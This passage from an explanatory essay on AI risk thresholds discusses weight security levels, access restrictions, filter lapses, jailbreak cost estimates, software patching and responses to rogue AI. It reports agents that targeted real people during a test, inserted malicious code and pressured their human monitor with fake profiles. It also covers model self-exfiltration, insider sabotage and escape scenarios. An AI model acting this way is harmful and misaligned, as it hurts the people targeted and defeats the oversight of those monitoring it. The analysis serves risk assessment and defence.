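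Under Meta's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model". If either of two models would be enough for an attack, neither counts as critical, because the attack could happen without it.

Risk can also build up across companies in small steps, as uplift does when each model is compared only with the one before. If the industry's total risk starts at 0.5% a year and each new release increases it by a tenth, the eighth release takes it above 1%. Each release adds less than 0.1 percentage points, so each may look acceptable to the company responsible. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

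### Reporting both kinds of risk

Anthropic responds to this problem by assessing both marginal and absolute risk in its Risk Reports. The February report describes marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim is to be candid even when a model poses an absolute risk but adds little to the risk competitors already pose.

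A company's absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every company behaved as it does. The name is slightly confusing, because this figure is not the actual total. In the misuse column, suppose one company has already dropped its safeguards. If a second company does the same, its marginal risk is zero but its absolute risk is 1%. If it keeps its safeguards, its absolute risk is 0.1%, even though the world still faces a 1% risk because of the first company. A company therefore can't improve its absolute figure by pointing to a reckless rival.

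Marginal and absolute standards put the upper edge in different places. In the first worked example, the misuse edge for an openly available model was at level 45. If a rival already offers an open model at level 60, another at 60 may add very little risk, so a marginal standard would put the edge at about 60. When someone releases a model at 63, the marginal edge moves to 63. An absolute standard would keep the edge at 45 throughout. A company that looked only at marginal risk could therefore believe it had never left the useful-but-safe range, while the industry moved 18 points past the level that companies would accept if they acted together.

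Marginal risk is still worth knowing, because a company can't tell from absolute risk alone whether delaying its own release would make the world safer. Absolute risk is also harder to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and the estimate is for a hypothetical industry. And a company that publishes both figures can still act on the more convenient one.

### What a test of the model alone can settle

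A model can be too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues describe this kind of "inability" argument as one of several ways to show that a model is safe, alongside arguments that rely on the controls around it or on its good behaviour. On the invented scale, the misuse edge is 45 with open access and 65 with limited access. A model below 45 is acceptable in both settings, and one above 65 is acceptable in neither. Between those levels, whether the model is safe depends on who has access to it. Testing a model alone can therefore show that a weak model is safe, but it often can't show that a stronger one is dangerous in the setting where people use it.

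One advantage of such a test is that a developer can run it before anyone has decided how to deploy the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to keep testing models, but to give defenders early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to lead this work. A developer that builds the best attack tool it can may discover that its model is dangerous in a way it can't fix, and would then have to admit this or release the model anyway.

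Anthropic has moved some way towards using thresholds like this. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report. METR's November review treated the early-warning threshold for automated research in much the same way, since it could judge the risk to be low even though the models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

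The drawback is that a company under pressure to release a model can hurry through a review more easily than it can ignore a firm promise to stop. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He would rather developers honour their thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count.

The threshold that triggers a review should be no higher than the lowest edge among the settings a developer might realistically choose, which is 45 in the example. A company that vets its users might then continue to 65, but one that planned to publish the weights would have to stop or change its plans.

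## How far do secure weights and restricted access raise the edge?

A company that vets its users can run a model that would be dangerous to release openly, but only as long as nobody else gets a copy of the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on rented computers, where the developer's misuse filters, identity checks and account bans don't apply. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the copy.

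Much of what makes a public model safe may be outside its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anyone who stole the weights of either product would therefore have the weights of both.

Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief could generate a billion tokens for less than $5,000.

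### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and divided security into five levels. Each level is the security a developer needs against a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual hackers, and capable groups that aren't trying very hard |
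| 3 | Attempts by crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, concentrating on this target |

Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as keeping the weights on servers and off laptops, and it doesn't cover insiders. At Level 3, few people have access to the weights, and those who do must work through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. These limits help because a frontier model's weights are so large. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them all, which gives the developer time to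 notice.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an early attempt to set out the requirements for Level 5, describes attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND points out that even the most advanced states rarely mount such operations. But a model good enough to shift the balance of power between states would be an obvious target, so a developer may need more security as its models improve just to keep the chance of theft constant.

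Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with perhaps a few starting on Level 4.

### Where Anthropic's protections fall on the scale

Anthropic calls its current set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and first used them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to stop people from obtaining the weights illicitly.

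The security part of ASL-3 is close to RAND's Level 3 but does not cover all of it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on companies' safety claims, quotes Anthropic as saying that it is highly protected against most attackers, including "organized cybercrime groups" and "corporate espionage teams". RAND puts both at Level 3, but that level also includes insiders, and ASL-3 leaves out the most dangerous ones. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated. Attacks by states are also out of scope, and Mowshowitz objects that this was still true in August 2026, when Anthropic had a model stronger than any it had released.

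Anthropic excluded these insiders because it thought that a catastrophe with known weapons would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a reusable way past the safeguards was more likely to give them that access than a theft was. This is plausible if the thief is a state that keeps the model to itself, but less so if the thief publishes the weights, which would give everyone unguarded access at once. The commentary recommends Level 3 for current models because criminals might steal and publish the weights. It argues that real assurance would take Level 5, but that even a careful company shouldn't build it alone while less careful ones rush ahead.

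Under its earlier policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against weight theft by states once its models reached the threshold for automated AI research, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Version 3, from February 2026, mentions Level 4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI describes this as weakening future commitments, though Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

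The current version recommends roughly Level 4 security once a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons or for automated research. Anthropic's own plan for the automated research threshold includes "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April 2026. The company argues that if it paused to add stronger measures while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

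That is a serious argument about what one company should do, but it doesn't change how easily a state could steal the weights. If Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold for automated research, as METR thought plausible, the company was protecting them less well than it thinks the industry should protect such models.

### Limiting who can use a model

Secure weights don't stop a customer from misusing a model through its ordinary interface, so developers also restrict access. The lightest restriction is a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges for everyone. A developer can then exempt people it trusts, as Anthropic does after vetting them manually. OpenAI similarly offers vetted access for cyber work, because defenders often need help with tasks that a public filter has to block. In a staged release, selected customers get the model first. The tightest restriction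 is to keep the model inside the company.

Suppose one person in a million would use a dangerous model for a mass attack. A group of 100 million users would include about 100 such people. A random group of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one, and checks that catch nine out of ten such people would reduce that chance to 0.1%. But someone planning an attack has a good reason to apply for special access, so applicants are not a random sample. If one such person does apply, the same checks will approve them 10% of the time.

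Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a staged release. It was the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described it as available to certain customers but not to the public. Through Project Glasswing, defenders used the model to look for flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

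The restriction did not hold completely. That same month, Anthropic followed up an outside tip and found that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to models. The Next Web reports that this exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that anyone used this access for weapons. He would worry more about distillation, which means training another model on a stronger one's outputs.

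There is weak evidence that restricted access reduces misuse. All the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved models from its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, which the public can use. But those models have far more users than Mythos, and the cases include only misuse that Anthropic caught.

Anthropic's Model 2 is an example of the tightest restriction. The company has no plans to release it, though not necessarily because it is dangerous. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. Customers can't misuse Model 2 if it stays unreleased, but someone could still steal it, which Mowshowitz thinks would be extremely bad.

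### Eleven months without filters

Access limits can also fail through unnoticed mistakes. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

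Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to outside vendors. It now admits that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled kind of attacker. If one person in a million is a would-be mass attacker, the chance of at least one among 50,000 people is about 5%. The true figure could be much lower, because few people knew that the filters were off, or higher, because someone planning an attack could have applied for the work.

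After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found a few conversations about information with both harmless and harmful uses, but nothing that clearly looked like misuse.

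Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. The review supports this reasonably well, though it relied on one Claude model to find the suspicious transcripts, and a patient attacker might have asked only harmless-looking questions. Anthropic also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. It revised its February rating of the risk from known weapons, raising it from very low to low. When it published that rating, the gap had been open for nine months, and the company had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

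An estimate of how often safeguards fail should therefore include failures to switch them on. Developers usually measure how well a filter resists attack, which leaves those failures out. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 95% of the traffic, about 6% of dangerous requests get through, and most of those were never checked.

### How much does it cost to get past the safeguards?

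Even when safeguards are running, some are much stronger than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

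| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but puts in little effort. A skilled attacker could probably do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, so a good result does not show that a model is secure. The results date from July 2026, and newer models have come out since.

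How well a $14,000 cost deters an attacker depends on who the attacker is. It might deter a lone novice, especially one who can't tell in advance whether the money will produce anything. A team with $2 million would spend less than 1% of its budget. The best safeguards in this comparison may therefore be adequate for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, which concerns people with basic training, but too weak for its novel-weapons threshold, which concerns funded teams.

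FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so everyone's safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards within reach. This is true only if that model is capable enough to help them, since a poorly guarded model below the misuse edge adds little risk. FAR.AI's prices measure the safeguards but not how much a successful attacker would gain from each model.

### From leak probabilities to an edge

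Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year that someone steals its weights and a 10% chance that its safeguards fail against someone malicious. If the two are independent, the chance that a malicious actor gets the unguarded capability is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

Whether thefts and safeguard failures are independent doesn't matter much. The figure would be 10% if every theft happened in a year when the safeguards failed anyway, and 15% if the two never happened in the same year.

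In the first worked example, the edge for misuse with open access was at level 45, where the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1%. That chance doubled with every 5 points. If a model causes no catastrophe unless it leaks, restricting access multiplies the chance of catastrophe by the chance of a leak. The edge then rises to the level at which this product is 1%.

| Chance of theft | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance of a leak | Edge |
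|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 59 |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 62 |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 67 |
| An equally capable open-weight model exists | Makes no difference | 100% | 45 |

Restricted access raises the edge by 14 points in the first row. Perfect security would add only about 3 more, while perfect safeguards would add about 8, because the safeguards are more likely to fail than the security. Perfect security could easily become the larger gain if a state decided to steal the weights. With a 60% chance of theft, the chance of a leak would be 64%, and the edge would fall to about 48.

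The edge of 65 in the earlier example depends on access limits that cut the risk to a sixteenth, which means a leak chance of about 6%. A developer could reach that by reducing the chance of theft to 2% and the chance of safeguard failure to a little over 4%.

The edge also depends on how many developers have comparable models. If five companies have equally capable models, each with an independent 14.5% chance of a leak, the chance that at least one model leaks is 54%. This lowers the edge for the industry to about 49, just below the level at which systems become useful for safety research. The industry would therefore have no useful-but-safe range, even though each company could correctly report that its own model was safe up to 59.

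### How long does restriction last?

The last row of the table applies as soon as someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. RAND similarly notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published the weights. How long a restriction is worth having therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores published by Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight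 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. For a safety decision, the lag in the dangerous ability matters more than the general lag. Suppose open-weight models took six to seven months to match Mythos Preview at hacking. Defenders who got access in April 2026 would have had until October or November. A lag measured from public models also understates how long a developer can keep an internal model to itself. If Model 2 was a month ahead of the best public model, its developer had about a month more than the measured lag.

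Suppose capability rises by 3 points a month on the invented scale. With a lag of three months, open-weight models are 9 points behind, so they reach the open-access edge of 45 when the best closed models are at 54. From then on, the total risk of misuse exceeds the tolerance no matter how well anyone guards the closed models. The useful-but-safe range is 4 points wide, and developers pass through it in about six weeks. With a lag of six months, open-weight models would not reach 45 until the best closed models were at 63, so the chance of leaks would set the edge first, at 59. The range would then be 9 points wide, and developers would take three months to pass through it.

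Better security cannot extend this period beyond the lag. A model with a 14.5% yearly chance of leaking has less than a 4% chance of leaking within three months, so its developer would probably keep it contained for the whole period anyway. Security matters much more if the lag is long, or if a thief could shorten it for everybody by publishing the weights.

A competitor can also catch up without stealing weights. Distillation passes on some of a closed model's abilities, possibly without its safeguards, and Mowshowitz notes that others are already distilling Anthropic's models. An employee may reveal how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

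The lag would grow if the leading open-weight developers withheld their most dangerous models or removed hazardous knowledge from them before publishing.

### Why the same measures do little about accidents

Weight security and access limits work well against misuse and theft because both require a malicious person to get hold of the model. These measures also help if danger means autonomous survival, since a closed model can't run itself elsewhere without its weights. Hardware that limits outgoing data slows a model trying to copy itself out, just as it slows a human thief. However, Mowshowitz is not yet convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from getting out.

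Weight security helps much less against sabotage by a model that already works inside the company. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it noted that the threats behind one of its automated-research thresholds "generally do not depend on model weight theft". Those threats involved AI systems acting on their own within the company.

Accidents can happen without a malicious user or a stolen copy of the model. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. Nobody running the test intended this, and a government institute that tests AI for safety is exactly the kind of user a vetting scheme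 would approve.

Restricted access can even make such incidents more likely for each user, because trusted users often get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, before release, some outside organisations test its models with reduced protections against hacking. After the incidents of 2026, the company asked all of these organisations to commit to a set of safety practices.

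Weight security changes none of the four numbers in the accident formula. Restricting access mainly reduces one of them, the number of tasks, and that may not be enough. Suppose a company keeps a model internal, so that it does a tenth as many tasks as it would for the public. If a missed error in the company's own training code does 20 times as much harm as one in a typical customer's work, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data, so it does important work even though the public can't use it.

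## How much do defences and government response change what counts as dangerous?

Restricting access to a model only delays attackers from getting an equally good one. The harm they can do then depends on how well others have prepared. If power companies have repaired their software and hospitals have working backups, a model that could have caused a catastrophe a year earlier may no longer be able to. In the formula for the upper edge, these preparations are part of the deployment environment, *E*, and they can raise the edge even for a model that anyone can download.

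### Stopping an attack on a power grid

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such preparations "adaptation", meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability without changing what the capability is or who has it. The paper describes a sequence in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusal training and access limits act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying that harm before it grows.

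One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at finding intruders before they act. To defend against it, grid operators could use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, and warn one another about attacks. If the power fails anyway, the remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation, and a restart plan that the grid's engineers have practised. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that any would work well.

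The effects of separate defences multiply. Suppose deterrence halves the number of attempts, better software halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, and faster repair halves the chance that a success becomes a catastrophe. Together they cut the risk to an eighth. On the invented scale, where the risk of misuse doubles with every 5 points, that raises the open-access edge from 45 to 60, even though each improvement is modest by itself.

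A remedy can also keep an event below the severity floor. A six-hour blackout is mostly a nuisance, but the same blackout could kill thousands of people if it lasted three weeks.

Adaptation can be very slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

### How long do defenders have?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available for these preparations an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a dangerous ability first appears in the leading models to when it becomes widespread. A clear forecast gives defenders more time, because they can start before the ability exists.

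Toner, who works on AI policy, doubts that governments could prevent the spread indefinitely, because a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even actual nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although they benefit from a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium.

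So Toner would delay the spread and use the time to build defences. If a defence takes 24 months to build, 6 months' warning from forecasters still leaves an 18-month gap. Open-weight models taking another 6 months to catch up would cut society's exposure to 12 months. Recent estimates of the open-weight lag range from 3 to 7 months, so the 6 months assumed here may be optimistic.

Toner acknowledges that the idea has limits. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also leaves out AI takeover. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

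Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time, because they predict that organisations will change slowly and AI will take decades to transform the economy. The benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

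Slow adoption of AI can hurt defence as well as help it. Hospitals and power companies are cautious and take years to adopt new technology. A criminal gang has no regulator to satisfy and no old equipment to keep running, so it would probably use a new model before they did, even if both got it on the same day.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

Software security is a good test of this because people count the flaws, the attacks and the repairs. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the 2025 total at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing.

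Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That is only partly reassuring, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably by a stricter standard, but their count is rising too. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

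Defenders seem to have gained more than attackers so far. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and repair has gone much less well.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, has produced the clearest public record. Anthropic also searches open-source software with its own models and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of that ledger.

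| Entries in Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In those eight weeks, the ledger gained one fix for about every 800 new findings. VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure".

That is too harsh, because maintainers have never seen most of the 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the same review by VulnCheck counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 217 marked fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

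The ledger also seems to be out of date. VulnCheck had found 442 recorded vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later count from Anthropic, in which 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects had confirmed patches, still only 12%.

According to the same article, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may be easier to fix than the ones in open-source projects, and Anthropic may count them differently. But it also has the staff, the models and the authority to change its own code, whereas an open-source project may have only a few volunteer maintainers.

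### Why repair sets the limit

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after several people have done their part. Someone has to find it, check that it is real, report it, write a patch and install the patch. For a rough estimate:

Share of flaws removed = found × reported × fixed × installed

Each term is a share of the flaws that got through the previous step. Suppose AI finds 80% of the flaws that an attacker could use, people report 15% of those, maintainers fix 10% of the reports, and users install 70% of the patches. Then less than 1% of the flaws disappear. An AI that found every flaw would raise this only to about 1%. If people instead reported 90% of the findings and maintainers fixed 90% of the reports, 45% of the flaws would disappear, even if the AI found no more of them.

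If the risk of catastrophe were proportional to the number of flaws left, removing 45% of them would raise the edge by a little over 4 points. This is probably optimistic, since an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital network has 20 usable flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and using each one. The attacker gets in 99.9% of the time. Fixing half the flaws lowers that only to 97%, and fixing all but two lowers it to 51%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs.

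Anthropic knows that human work is the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service offers free scans to projects that opt in. VulnCheck complains that the service shifts the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

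Finding flaws can even make matters worse for a while. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed it becomes easier to attack. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, because this is easier than finding new flaws. After an autonomous research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, attackers were exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. If a tenth of the unpatched systems had been patched each day, about two thirds would still have been exposed when the attacks began.

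Four days now looks slow. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck ran to study attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR vulnerabilities on 8 November 2026, and within 24 hours attackers were exploiting five flaws on the decoys. Volunteer projects and small clinics can't reliably patch that fast.

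Large organisations also have trouble patching. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. It also lists outages in a single week of November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple, which suggest that hurried patching is breaking things. Defenders who patch more slowly to avoid outages risk being attacked in the meantime.

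### Why biology is harder to patch

Once a programmer has written a patch, millions of computers can download it within a day. A vaccine takes longer because it has to be safe to inject into healthy people and somebody has to manufacture every dose. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that effort was unusually fast and very well funded. An adaptation buffer of six months is therefore long enough to repair a good deal of software but too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

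The most useful biological defences are probably those that work before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

Monitoring can make an outbreak much smaller by letting people respond sooner. If infections double every week, 100 cases become about 51,000 in nine weeks and about 410,000 in 12, so responding three weeks sooner means facing about one-eighth as many cases. Early detection does not stop the first infections, but it might keep an attack below a high severity floor.

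Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's warning that the models behind Deep Research, a tool it released in 2025, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. A defence that takes three years to build would not be ready until 2028, even if work had started in 2025. For a developer deciding what to release now, the limit on safe help with biology therefore depends almost entirely on defences that already exist.

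### What can a government do about an AI on the loose?

If an AI system has escaped human control and copied itself around the world, governments have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. All three are meant for an extreme case in which the system threatens the survival of the government or humanity.

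One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. A strong pulse reaches a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do. A metal building without windows can weaken a pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid fails. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

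Another option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the US. The US government might therefore be able to take those servers offline with help from a few allies, and most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the names exist for human convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, besides satellites and private networks. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial controls, and people would still have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet.

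The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, since defenders could give their software whole data centres while the rogue AI has to steal its computing power. But both ideas are highly speculative, and a hunter/killer AI able to beat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

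These options add very little to the takeover edge, because they come too late and do too much harm. Suppose people can contain an escaped system 90% of the time if they notice it before it spreads, for example by cutting power to one data centre, but only 10% of the time afterwards. If they notice early in half of all cases, the system survives 50% of the time. Doubling the success rate of the late measures lowers the survival rate only to 45%, while noticing early in 90% of cases lowers it to 18%. Vermeer leaves local measures out of the analysis but says they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets, and concludes that countries should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

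*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers a world with defences good enough to stop even a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. In that world, openly available AI would no longer be an existential danger, and there would be no takeover edge at any level of capability. Vermeer's findings suggest that the actual world is nowhere near this, at least once a system has spread.

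Governments would also have to work out what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later, according to RAND's full report on the exercise. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. Participants wanted faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis.

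An exercise like this tests what officials think they would do, but not whether it would work. The attribution problem is real, though. When agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company could not tell whose they were.

### Reporting incidents, at home and abroad

Reporting rules are meant to shorten that period of confusion. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

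The difference could matter a great deal if an incident is still growing. A system that doubles its copies every three days would have twice as many after 72 hours and 32 times as many after 15 days. But the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, so even a strict one doesn't shorten the time to discovery, which may be the slowest part. Anthropic took seven months to discover the attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

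A report to a state government is also of limited use if the harm is abroad. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could help in the RAND exercise's scenario, where one government might otherwise blame another for an attack that no government had ordered. It would also be a precondition for the more drastic measures in Vermeer's paper, because several of them would look like acts of war if they weren't explained.

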